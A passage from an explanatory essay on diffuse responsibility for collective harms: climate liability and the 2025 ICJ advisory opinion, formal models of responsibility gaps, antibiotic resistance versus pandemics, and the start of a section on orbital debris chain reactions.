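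When applied to the climate, this test counts too many people as causes. It includes a motorist along with the largest coal company, and it doesn't determine how much each should pay. Hiller and Heitzig propose measuring responsibility by how much an act raises the probability of the harm. This distinguishes the motorist from the coal company, but a court would still have to decide how small an increase it could ignore.

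### Failure to regulate

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, gave its opinion on what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gases and what follows if they fail to do it. The case began when law students at the University of the South Pacific persuaded the government of Vanuatu to take up their idea of seeking the court's opinion. Courtoy reports in *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague* that 132 of the 193 UN members co-sponsored the resolution requesting it, and that more states and organizations took part than in any earlier case.

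The court's reasoning in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) depends on separating whether a state has broken the law from whether it owes compensation. A state can break the law without causing damage, so a court can find a violation without tracing anyone's emissions to a particular flood.

States have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The court held that this duty applies even when the harm comes from many acts in many countries and it is difficult to identify any one state's share. A state meets the duty by acting with due diligence, which requires it to use all the means at its disposal to prevent the harm. It has to pass suitable laws, enforce them and monitor whether companies obey them. The standard is stricter for states with more money and expertise, and it rises as the danger becomes clearer or cleaner technology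 becomes available.

This duty is part of customary law, the rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and accept them as law, so a government cannot escape it by leaving a treaty. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, points out that the duty still binds the United States after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

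Companies and households produce most emissions, and some governments argued that a state is not responsible for what private parties do. The court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them, which may include licensing or subsidizing fossil fuels. The wrongful act is this failure, not the emissions themselves. Foster calls the duty to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the opinion. This duty addresses diffusion of responsibility inside a country, because a government that could have limited the emissions of millions of people is responsible for not doing so.

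Some governments also argued that the climate treaties had replaced the general rules on responsibility. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, they recorded that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. The court accepted that the article creates no liability but found no sign that governments had meant to set aside the general rules. This was a serious defeat for the large emitters, which had hoped the law required nothing of them beyond the Paris Agreement, which lets countries choose their own targets and has no penalties.

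### What an injured state would have to prove

A state that wants compensation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between another state's wrongful act and its own damage. Some governments said that nobody could ever show this for climate change, while others wanted courts to presume it. The court rejected both positions. Scientists can often establish whether climate change caused a flood or a drought. How much of the damage a particular state caused has to be decided on the evidence in each case, and the court conceded that the link is more tenuous than with local pollution.

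An injured state may claim against each state that broke the law, without bringing all of them into the case. The court relied here on its 2022 judgment in a dispute between Congo and Uganda over damage in a war with many participants. In that case, it had said that a court can divide responsibility among several actors, and it had awarded lump sums where the exact extent of the damage was uncertain. Congo received 325 million dollars, a small fraction of what it had claimed.

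Judge Georg Nolte voted for the opinion, but his declaration was more cautious about how far the ordinary rules can deal with climate damage. A simple calculation supports his caution. Suppose a country emitted 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 20 years, and would have emitted 400 million a year with due diligence. Only the extra 100 million tonnes a year, or 2 billion in total, result from its wrongful conduct. If people have emitted 2,500 billion tonnes altogether and damage is proportional to emissions, the country's wrongful share is 0.08%. An island state with 10 billion dollars of climate damage could then claim 8 million dollars from it. If all of the country's emissions over those 20 years counted, the claim would be 40 million dollars.

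The island would also have to prove the figure of 400 million, and the court gave no formula for calculating it. The court said that national targets under the Paris Agreement must together be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but it did not divide the necessary cuts among countries. It left open when the duties began, which matters a lot to countries that industrialized early. It also did not settle whether a state pays only for its own share or could have to pay for damage that others helped to cause.

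The court also held that states owe these duties to the whole world. Even a state that has suffered no particular damage may therefore demand that another stop breaking them, but it cannot claim compensation for itself. This makes enforcement a public good, because the state that sues bears the legal costs and the diplomatic trouble, while every state benefits if it wins. Small islands have the strongest reason to sue but the least money to do so. Courtoy criticizes the court for treating their claims formally by holding that the same rules of responsibility apply to every injured state.

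The opinion is not binding. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) explains that the body that requested an advisory opinion may decide whether to give effect to it. For a binding judgment, one state would have to sue another, and the court can hear such a case only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. China and the United States have not accepted it in general. The judges supported the opinion unanimously, as they had only four earlier advisory opinions. However, Courtoy counts 12 separate statements by judges who were not fully satisfied. National courts can use the opinion's reasoning against their own governments without anyone's consent.

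### A drug with 200 makers and a lake in Peru

American judges faced a related difficulty in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and decades later she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue a group of companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES sold. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove it had not made the pills.

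Suppose 1,000 women each suffered a million dollars of damage, and one company made a fifth of the pills. It probably injured about 200 of the women, and would owe them 200 million dollars if they could identify it as the maker. Under market-share liability, it instead pays 200,000 dollars to each of the 1,000 women, for the same total. No single payment matches what the company did to that woman, but over many cases the company pays for roughly the harm it caused. Kagan's calculation for chickens averages out in the same way.

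Market-share liability seems to fit emissions even better than it fits DES. Carbon dioxide mixes in the air, so every large emitter contributes to the same warming, whereas a single company caused each DES injury. But selling fossil fuels was legal, and people wanted them. Courts in several American states have rejected market-share liability even for dangerous drugs, and courts have seldom extended it to other products.

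The most important case against a single emitter was in Germany. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a lake that has grown as a glacier melted. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE, which has never had a power station in Peru. He asked RWE to pay a share of the cost of protecting the city from a flood. That share would equal the company's share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, which his lawyers first put at 0.47% and later at 0.38%, so he was seeking only about 17,000 euros.

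The Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected the claim on 28 May 2025. Its expert had estimated about a 1% chance that a flood would reach the house within 30 years, and any water that did would probably be too shallow and slow to do serious damage. But the judges held that German property law could in principle make a large emitter pay for protection against such a danger, even on another continent. RWE had argued that if it was liable, every motorist would be too. The judges answered that a company with such a large share of emissions was in a different position from an individual.

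Lliuya's lawyers called this a historic success, and RWE stressed that it had won. Both were right, but the court's statement about liability is weaker evidence of what other courts will do than an order to pay would be. The judges rejected the claim because the risk to Lliuya's house was low, so they never had to decide how much of the danger RWE had caused. Another German court could disagree with them.

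### From one company's emissions to heat damage

Researchers have tried to supply the missing link between an emitter and the damage. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin estimated how much individual fossil fuel companies had cost the world by making extreme heat worse. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the emissions from the company's own operations and from the fuels it sold.
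2. Run a climate model with all human emissions, then again without the company's, and compare the global temperatures.
3. Convert the difference into a change in the heat of the hottest days in each region.
4. Use past records of heat and economic growth to estimate how much income each region lost.

Emissions linked to Chevron, for example, had warmed the planet by about 0.025°C. This corresponds to about 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide at UNEP's ratio of half a trillionth of a degree per tonne. The resulting losses between 1991 and 2020 were $791 billion to $3.6 trillion, mostly outside the rich countries. The study's central estimate for all 111 companies combined was $28 trillion.

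Yann Quilcaille and colleagues (2025) studied 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and found that about a quarter would have been virtually impossible without climate change. Emissions linked to 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement accounted for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity since the late 19th century. The emissions of any one of these producers would have been enough to make possible at least 16 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible, which directly counters the defence that a single company makes no difference.

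The temperature steps are the strongest part of this work, because warming is nearly proportional to total emissions. The economic step is much less certain, as Chevron's range shows. In 2025 *Nature* retracted a different, widely cited study of climate damage by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues, after critics found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had strongly affected the results. That study also relied on past links between weather and economic growth, and its retraction shows how sensitive such estimates can be to errors in the data.

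When damage rises faster than temperature, the answer also depends on how researchers define a company's contribution. Suppose 14 identical companies have each caused 0.1°C of warming, for a total of 1.4°C, and damage grows with the square of the warming. A researcher could remove one company from the present world, which reduces the damage from 1.96 (1.4²) to 1.69 (1.3²), or add one company to a world without emissions, which raises the damage from 0 to 0.01 (0.1²).

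| Method | Share of the damage due to one company | Sum for all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the present world | 13.8% | 193% |
| Add it to a world without emissions | 0.5% | 7% |
| Divide by share of emissions | 7.1% | 100% |

Only the last method gives shares that add up to the whole, so it is best suited to dividing a bill. Removing a company is a reasonable way to find out what would have happened without it, but courts that used it against every company in turn would collect almost twice the damage.

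Another objection is that customers burned most of the fuel. An oil company, an airline and its passengers all contributed to the same tonne of carbon dioxide, and physics cannot determine which of them should pay for it. If Chevron had sold less oil, other companies would have made up some of the difference, as with the chemist whose replacement takes the weapons job. Callahan and Mankin leave out both this replacement and the benefits people got from the fuel. These objections show that a causal estimate alone cannot determine a fair payment, not that the companies did no harm.

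In 2024, New York tried to avoid much of this argument by passing the Climate Change Superfund Act. It requires the largest fossil fuel companies to pay 75 billion dollars over 25 years towards adapting the state to climate change, each according to its share of emissions. This is close to market-share liability, but the legislature chose the total. The US government sued to block the law. Mankin (2026) reports in a declaration to the court that one of the government's objections was that New York could not be certain these companies' emissions had harmed the state. Mankin answered by explaining how scientists trace particular harms to particular producers. His evidence is relevant to that objection, but the judges also have to decide whether a single state may regulate a worldwide problem.

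### Courts and the United Nations after the opinion

The World Court is one of three international courts that have recently given opinions on climate change. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave its opinion in May 2024 and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in July 2025. All three courts treat action on climate change as a legal duty. A request to the African Court was still pending in August 2026, according to IGSD (2026), an environmental law institute in Washington.

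Lawyers quickly began preparing the World Court's reasoning for use in other cases. In February 2026 the environmental law group ClientEarth (2026) published notes that sort passages of the opinion by the kind of lawsuit they could support, such as challenges to a government's overall climate policy. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found that Norway had not violated human rights when it licensed oil exploration in the Barents Sea, but said that a state must assess the emissions from burning the oil before it allows production. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and ordered it to set binding emissions targets. Both rulings concern what a government must do to prevent harm, which is easier for a court to decide than how much it owes for harm already done.

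Progress at the United Nations depends on governments again. Vanuatu drafted a General Assembly resolution to put the opinion into practice, and in February 2026 the US government was urging other countries to press Vanuatu to withdraw it.

### Can rules make exactly one person responsible?

Courts usually look for someone to blame after a harm. Some computer scientists have asked whether a group could arrange its decisions in advance so that responsibility never spreads across several people. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) define a person as responsible for an outcome if that person had a way to prevent it no matter what the others did. They call responsibility diffuse if this is true of two or more people at once.

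*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the definition with an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Two factories on a river decide at the same time whether to pollute it, and the fish die only if both do. If both pollute, each could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible and each can blame the other. The last column of the table shows a changed version of the example, in which pollution from one factory is enough to kill the fish.

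| What the factories do | Fish die only if both pollute | Fish die if either pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| Both pollute | Fish die; both factories responsible | Fish die; neither responsible |
| Only A pollutes | Fish live | Fish die; neither responsible |

The last column contains what Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap, an undesirable outcome for which nobody is responsible. Neither factory could have guaranteed that the fish would live, because the other might have polluted anyway. In another example, which they take from an earlier paper by Shi, a prisoner on death row needs the support of both a clemency board and the governor. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, each can say that its support alone would not have saved him.

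The bottom right cell shows a weakness in the definition. Only factory A polluted, and the fish would have lived if it had not, so A is rightly to blame under the ordinary legal test. Under the definition, A escapes blame because B might have polluted, even though B did not. The definition is therefore more useful for showing who had control over an outcome than for deciding who should pay.

Changing the order of decisions can sometimes close a gap. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance contest that requires a woman and a man in matching colours. If they choose their costumes separately and no colours match, none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann instead chooses last, knowing the men's colours, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a failure. No order of decisions helps the prisoner. Jiang and Naumov also prove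 that, even when everyone acts only once and in a fixed order, there is no efficient general way to check whether a set of rules allows gaps or diffusion.

Naumov and Tao study decisions in which people act in turn and know all the earlier moves. They prove that two people can avoid diffusion only if one of them is a dictator, meaning someone who can bring about any of the possible results whatever the other does. When there are just two possible results, yes and no, the proof is short. In a finite game of this kind, whenever A cannot guarantee a yes, B can guarantee a no, and the same holds with yes and no exchanged. That leaves three possibilities:

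- One person can guarantee both results and is a dictator.
- Both people can guarantee a yes. If the result is no, both are responsible.
- Both people can guarantee a no. If the result is yes, both are responsible.

They show that with more than two people, avoiding diffusion requires an "elected dictatorship", meaning the process must always reach a point where one person can choose freely among all the results. For example, a colonial assembly passes a bill and sends it either to the governor or to the king. If the king receives it, he decides alone. The governor must either pass it on to the king or return it to the assembly for a final decision. The assembly and the governor help choose who decides, and whoever decides is the only one responsible.

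Responsibility can be diffused even when there is a dictator. The US Congress is a dictator in this sense, since it can reject a bill or pass it and override a veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override him, both are responsible for its defeat. The theorem doesn't apply to a secret ballot, because people vote without seeing one another's choices. But if three people decide by majority, none of them can guarantee any result alone, so by the same definition nobody is responsible for a bad one.

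The theorem covers only rules under which at most one person is ever responsible, so it does not show that only a dictatorship can hold people to account. Courts often hold several parties responsible for parts of the same damage. The World Court avoided the problem in another way, by giving each state a duty that it can fulfil whatever the others do. Each government can regulate the emissions in its own territory, even though none can guarantee that warming will stay below 1.5°C.

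Until someone divides the remaining emissions among countries, almost every government can claim that its own target is a fair contribution, even if the targets together cut emissions too little, as they do now. A court could partly fix this by ruling that a particular country's target is too low, but it would have to decide what share of the remaining emissions that country may use. Governments have failed to agree on those shares in more than 30 years of climate negotiations.

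## Antibiotic resistance and pandemics: a slow and a sudden threat compared

Health ministries, hospitals and the World Health Organization (WHO) have to deal with both antibiotic resistance and pandemics. Resistance, the ability of bacteria to survive drugs that once killed them, has built up over about eighty years from billions of ordinary treatments. A pandemic can begin with one infection and reach every continent within months.

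### Why each course of antibiotics adds to resistance

In any large population of bacteria, a few can usually survive a given antibiotic. Some make an enzyme that breaks the drug down, and others pump it out of the cell. When a patient takes the drug, it kills the bacteria that compete with these few, including harmless ones in the gut, and the survivors multiply. Many resistance genes sit on small loops of DNA that bacteria pass to one another, even across species, so a harmless gut bacterium can make a dangerous one resistant. The patient may then carry the resistant bacteria home or into a hospital ward.

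Some of the harm from antibiotic use falls on the patients who take the drugs. Céire Costelloe and colleagues (2010) combined 24 studies and found that people who had taken an antibiotic for a urinary infection had about 2.5 times the usual odds of carrying resistant bacteria within two months, and 1.3 times within a year. But most of the harm falls on other people, who catch resistant bacteria later.

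An antibiotic prescription may still be right for the patient. Irene Petersen and colleagues (2007) used British medical records to estimate that it takes more than 4,000 courses to prevent one serious complication of a cold, sore throat or ear infection. For people over 65 with a chest infection, they estimated that 39 courses prevent one case of pneumonia.

Each year, people take about 40 billion daily doses of antibiotics, and resistance kills about 1.14 million people. By this crude calculation, there is one death for every 35,000 daily doses, or every 5,000 week-long courses. This is only an average, and it ignores the contribution of farms and poor sanitation, so one more course may do much less harm. Even if the harm were ten times lower, treating the older patient would be easy to justify and treating the cold would be doubtful, since most people recover from the complications that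 antibiotics might prevent.

Doctors have little reason to weigh an antibiotic's benefit to a patient against the harm resistance may later do to others. They can see the patient, but nobody can trace a later death to a particular prescription. The review *Prevention of antibiotic resistance* cites British figures in which nine in ten family doctors say they feel pressure to prescribe antibiotics, and 97% of patients who ask for them get them.

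Resistance to a particular drug can also have a threshold. American guidelines from 2010 advised doctors not to prescribe a common drug for bladder infections without a laboratory test if more than 20% of local bacteria resisted it. At that level the drug would still cure most patients, but once resistance passes it, nearly all of them get a different drug, and bacteria begin to adapt to that one too.

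### Deaths from resistance and from COVID-19

The most thorough count of deaths linked to antibiotic resistance is *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, published in *The Lancet* in 2024. It uses 520 million records to estimate deaths from 22 kinds of bacteria in 204 countries. It counts a death as "attributable" to resistance if the patient would have survived the same infection had the drugs worked. Deaths "associated" with resistance are all deaths from resistant infections, whether or not a working drug would have saved the patient.

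| | 1990 | 2019 | 2021 | 2050 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable deaths (millions) | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.91 |
| Associated deaths (millions) | 4.78 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 8.22 |
| Attributable deaths per 100,000 people | 19.8 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 20.4 |

Deaths associated with antibiotic resistance rose little between 1990 and 2019 because medicine and living conditions improved while resistance got worse. The growing share of resistant bacteria alone would have added 675,000 of these deaths a year, and a larger and older population another 2.5 million. But far fewer people of any given age were dying of sepsis, the organ failure that a severe infection can cause, and this prevented about 3.1 million deaths a year. Deaths attributable to resistance fell by 60% among children under five between 1990 and 2021, and rose by almost 90% among people over 70.

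The forecast is less alarming than it looks, because the rise in deaths between 2022 and 2050 comes from a larger and older population. If the population's age structure stayed the same, the death rate would fall slightly. In 2014 a review for the British government, led by the economist Jim O'Neill, warned of 10 million deaths a year by 2050. All these numbers are uncertain. An important step in the forecast was estimating which deaths involved sepsis, and the researchers had data for this from only 23 countries, which they applied to the rest of the world.

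WHO's surveillance measures resistance rather than deaths. According to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant, and resistance rose in over 40% of the monitored combinations of drug and bacterium between 2018 and 2023. The reported share of resistant infections may be too high in some countries because laboratories there mostly test patients whose first treatment has failed.

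COVID-19 killed far more people in a short time than antibiotic resistance did. The *Lancet* team estimated that COVID-19 killed 7.89 million people in 2021, almost seven times the number of deaths attributable to resistance that year. WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths during 2020 and 2021, about as many as resistance would cause in 13 years at its 2021 rate. But the *Lancet* team expects resistance to kill 39.1 million people between 2025 and 2050.

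A fair comparison also has to account for how rarely such pandemics occur. Marco Marani and colleagues (2021) used records going back four centuries to estimate a chance of about 2% a year for a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. If each one killed 15 million people, the average would be 300,000 deaths a year, about a quarter of the toll of resistance. But the influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million of the world's 1.8 billion people, and the same share today would be about 230 million. If a pandemic that deadly had a 0.5% chance of occurring each year, the average would be over 1.1 million deaths a year, as many as resistance causes. Nobody knows the chance of such a pandemic well enough to say which threat is worse.

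### Do sudden threats get more attention?

News editors prefer sudden disasters. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) examined American television coverage of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. To have the same chance of appearing on the news, a food shortage had to kill roughly 40,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption. News coverage also made the US government more likely to send aid.

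But attention after a disaster doesn't mean that governments prepare for the next one. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. The paper estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage, which suggests that politicians were spending too little on it. Malhotra later said that US spending on disaster relief had increased 13-fold since 1988, according to The Dish's *Prevention Isn't Good Politics* (2012).

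The 15-dollar figure may be too high, because a few very large storms and floods account for much of the damage and can distort an average. The US National Institute of Building Sciences (2019) estimated that federal grants for disaster protection save about 6 dollars per dollar spent, so the neglect would still be costly. Voters may also be easier to persuade than the election results suggest. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in the journal *Political Behavior* that associated opposition to preparedness spending with missing or mistaken information, not with a lack of experience with disasters.

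Spending on epidemics has followed a similar pattern. After the attacks of 2001, the United States gave state and local health departments large grants to prepare for emergencies. The main grant programme shrank from 940 million dollars in 2002 to 675 million in 2020, a cut of about half after inflation. WHO roughly halved its 2014–15 budget for outbreaks and crises shortly before Ebola spread through West Africa. Congress then approved 5.4 billion dollars to fight Ebola. When Zika arrived in 2016, Congress took seven months to approve new money, and in the meantime the government moved more than 500 million dollars out of the Ebola budget.

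Governments can neglect both sudden and slow threats. They pay to fight a sudden threat while it is killing people, then lose interest once it has passed. Antibiotic resistance never produces that kind of emergency, and it gets steady but weak attention. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries now have a plan against resistance, up from 79 in 2017. Only 22% of countries say their plans are fully carried out and adequately funded.

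### Kuhlemann's "unsexy" risks

The lawyer Karin Kuhlemann (2019) argues in *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* that some risks attract money and airtime because they are sudden, involve technology and fit neatly into one field of expertise. Others build up gradually from ordinary behaviour and have causes that span several disciplines. People get used to each small deterioration, which the geographer Jared Diamond called "creeping normalcy", and experts tend to play these risks down or treat them as some other problem. Kuhlemann thinks these gradual risks may be more urgent than the ones people prefer to discuss.

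Resistance fits her description well. Climate change fits it too, but governments hold a large conference on it every year, and it gets far more attention than asteroids or engineered viruses. That attention has not led to enough action, but her claim was partly about attention itself. In *The Systemic Risk Perspective*, the sociologist Ortwin Renn makes the related argument that "systemic" risks, which cross borders and have complex causes, often get less attention than they deserve. His examples include financial crises and cyberattacks, which can be very sudden, so complexity may explain more of the neglect than slowness does.

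Kuhlemann's main example, overpopulation, is her weakest. The average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in the 1960s to less than half that, and the UN's 2024 projections have the world's population peaking at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The fastest-growing countries are mostly poor ones that emit little carbon dioxide per person. Forecasts made in the 1960s of mass famine proved wrong, and forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China gave people good reasons to distrust campaigns against population growth. Two billion more people will still put pressure on land and water, but a risk can get little attention because people have examined it and found it less urgent than they had feared. To prove that a risk is neglected, she would have to compare the attention each risk gets with the harm it is likely to do. That is at least possible for antibiotic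 resistance, because researchers can count the deaths.

### Using fewer antibiotics and paying for new ones

One of the cheapest ways to reduce antibiotic prescribing is to tell doctors how their prescribing rates compare with others'. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues (2016) ran a randomized trial with 1,581 English practices whose prescribing rates were in the highest fifth for their areas. England's chief medical officer wrote to the doctors in half of them, saying that 80% of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics. Over the next six months, these practices issued 127.0 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 patients, compared with 131.3 in the others. This 3.3% difference amounted to about 73,000 fewer prescriptions. The researchers also tested posters and leaflets for patients, which had no clear effect.

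This is strong evidence because the practices that got the letter were chosen at random. But the effect is small. Sending the letter to every practice in the highest fifth would reduce prescribing in England by less than 1%. The letter appeals to doctors' wish not to stand out, but it doesn't make the harm resistance does to other patients any more visible to them.

Bans on farm use of antibiotics have had more effect. Farmers used to add low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. One of these drugs, avoparcin, is closely related to vancomycin, which hospitals reserve for dangerous infections. Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues (2001) found that in Danish chickens, the share of one common gut bacterium resistant to this class of drugs fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs, the bacteria carried the genes for resistance to avoparcin and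 another drug, tylosin, together, so the share stayed at about 20% until farmers also cut back on tylosin. The European Union banned all antibiotic growth promoters in 2006.

Karen Tang and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of restrictions on farm antibiotics and found clear reductions in resistant bacteria in animals. There was less evidence of a benefit to humans, and most of it came from people who work with animals. Still, a ban on using antibiotics to make animals grow faster is easier to defend than rationing them for patients, because the animals don't need faster growth to survive.

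Using fewer antibiotics does not quickly reverse resistance. According to UKHSA's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025*, the National Health Service used 10.7% fewer antibiotics in 2025 than in 2019, but resistant bloodstream infections rose by 16.8%. Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) reports that in the European Union, bloodstream infections with *Klebsiella* bacteria that resist last-resort drugs rose by 72% over the same years, though governments had aimed for a 5% fall.

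Without the cuts in use, the rise might have been steeper. But resistant bacteria can persist for years after people stop taking a drug, and they travel between countries. Peter Collignon and colleagues (2018) found that, across countries, high resistance was more closely correlated with poor sanitation and weak government than with antibiotic use. Hospital hygiene also helps. European bloodstream infections with MRSA, a resistant bacterium that spreads in hospitals, were 19% lower in 2025 than in 2019, according to UA.News' *Frequency of antibiotic-resistant infections increased in the EU in 2025*.

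Doctors should keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't adapt to it, but a company that sells little of it can go broke. The American firm Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy ten months later. In 2022 England began paying up to 10 million pounds a year for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much its hospitals used, so that the companies could earn money without pushing sales. It has since opened the scheme to other drugs, with payments of up to 20 million pounds.

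Both of the original drugs were already on the market, so it is still unproven that the scheme can lead to new ones. Kevin Outterson (2021) estimated that a company needs about 3.1 billion dollars in worldwide payments over ten years to make such a drug worthwhile. England's maximum payment is less than a tenth of that, and other countries can free ride because they can buy the drug once it exists. WHO counted 90 antibacterial products in clinical development in 2025, down from 97 two years earlier.

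### One infection, then millions of small decisions

Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from animals at a market in Wuhan or from a laboratory accident. Either way, it started with one infection or very few. As with a nuclear launch, a single failure of prevention can be enough to start a pandemic. But once the virus is spreading, its course depends on whether millions of people travel, go to work with a cough or open a window.

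Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others, and people then reduce the contacts through which the virus spreads. The table shows the spread from one case over ten rounds of infection.

| Reduction in contacts | People infected by each case | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 9,537 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1,024 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 58 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 1 |

Cutting carbon dioxide emissions by a fifth prevents about a fifth of the warming they would have caused. Here, cutting contacts by a fifth prevents almost nine tenths of the cases in the tenth round, because each avoided infection would have led to many more. Cutting contacts by more than 60% makes the outbreak shrink. These figures apply only to the early spread, because many people are immune later.

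People also have a selfish reason to be careful during a pandemic, at least if the disease frightens them. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2021) used mobile phone data to compare neighbouring American areas with different rules in the spring of 2020. Visits to shops and other businesses fell by 60%, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. Fear makes people less careful with antibiotics, because worried patients ask for them.

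The two threats can also make each other worse. WHO reported in 2024 that about three quarters of hospital patients with COVID-19 had received antibiotics, although only 8% also had a bacterial infection. Most people who died in the 1918 influenza pandemic probably died of bacterial pneumonia that followed the virus. Antibiotics can now treat many such cases. If resistance continues to spread, the same virus would kill more people, and some of those deaths would result from decades of unnecessary prescriptions.

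### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

A country can act against antibiotic resistance on its own, as England did by writing to its doctors and Denmark did by regulating its farms. Protection against a new virus depends much more on other countries, because the first cases may appear anywhere. The country that reports them may also suffer for it. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days.

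WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to improve on this. But countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and companies that used them would provide some of the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. In a pandemic, WHO would aim to receive 20% of what participating manufacturers produce, at least half of it as a donation.

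Developed countries want pathogen samples and data shared quickly, and have resisted making every user sign an enforceable contract with WHO. Developing countries fear that without such contracts they would give up their data and still have to wait for vaccines, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that the African countries have proposed keeping samples and data in national or regional collections, which companies could use only after signing such a contract.

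The talks failed to produce an annex in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026, which met during an Ebola outbreak. In September, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, and some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from an advocacy group that sides with developing countries. After another two weeks of talks in November, member states promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even then, 60 countries would have to ratify the agreement before it took effect. The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, is unlikely to ratify it.

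In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that it could not afford. Four years later, WHO's members agreed on rules for pandemic influenza, under which vaccine makers sign contracts that reserve part of their output for WHO. Enforceable contracts are therefore possible, but Indonesia could bargain because companies needed its samples. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days from a genetic sequence that Chinese scientists had let colleagues publish online. Once the sequence of the next virus is public, the country that discovered it may have little to bargain with, so developing countries want the contracts in place beforehand.

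## Satellite orbits: small decisions that can end in a chain of collisions

Debris in orbit can multiply much as an epidemic does when each case infects more than one other person. In *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), the NASA scientists Kessler and Cour-Palais described how colliding satellites break into fragments, which may hit other satellites and produce more fragments. They thought this chain reaction, now known as the Kessler syndrome, could begin to form a belt of debris around the Earth before 2000, although early limits on launches could delay it.

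Each satellite or rocket stage left in orbit gives fragments from a collision one more thing to hit. A collision that would once have done limited damage therefore becomes more likely to lead to others, even though nobody who launches a satellite intends to start a chain of collisions.

### How one collision leads to others

In low Earth orbit, the region up to 2,000 kilometres above the ground, traces of air slow objects until they fall and burn up. A fragment at 400 kilometres usually falls within months or a few years, but one at 900 kilometres may stay up for centuries. Debris builds up wherever breakups produce fragments faster than the air removes them.

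Lewis and Kessler, in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, studied the fragments from collisions in space and impact tests on the ground. They found that a satellite typically breaks into about 112 pieces heavy enough to destroy another satellite of the same mass. At 10 kilometres a second, a 0.6-kilogram piece is enough to destroy a 750-kilogram satellite.

Suppose that the fragments from one breakup cause r further breakups, on average, before they fall. If r is less than 1, the chain dies out, and the total number of breakups, including the first, is

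1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

The total is two breakups if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Because r rises in proportion to the number of satellites the fragments can hit, it reaches 1 at some critical number of satellites, which Lewis and Kessler call the runaway threshold. Between a lower, "unstable" threshold and this one, debris increases but eventually levels off.

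A real chain reaction of this kind would be much slower than the one in the 2013 film *Gravity*, which wrecks spacecraft within hours. Lewis and Kessler counted about 10,000 satellites and rocket stages between 450 and 1,020 kilometres. Their figures for size and speed imply that, if these objects were spread evenly and could not steer, a single fragment would hit one about once in 8,500 years. The 112 heavy fragments from a breakup would together cause another breakup about once in 75 years. Crowded layers are more dangerous than this average, but even there a chain reaction would take decades to develop.

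### Twice the satellites, four times the collisions

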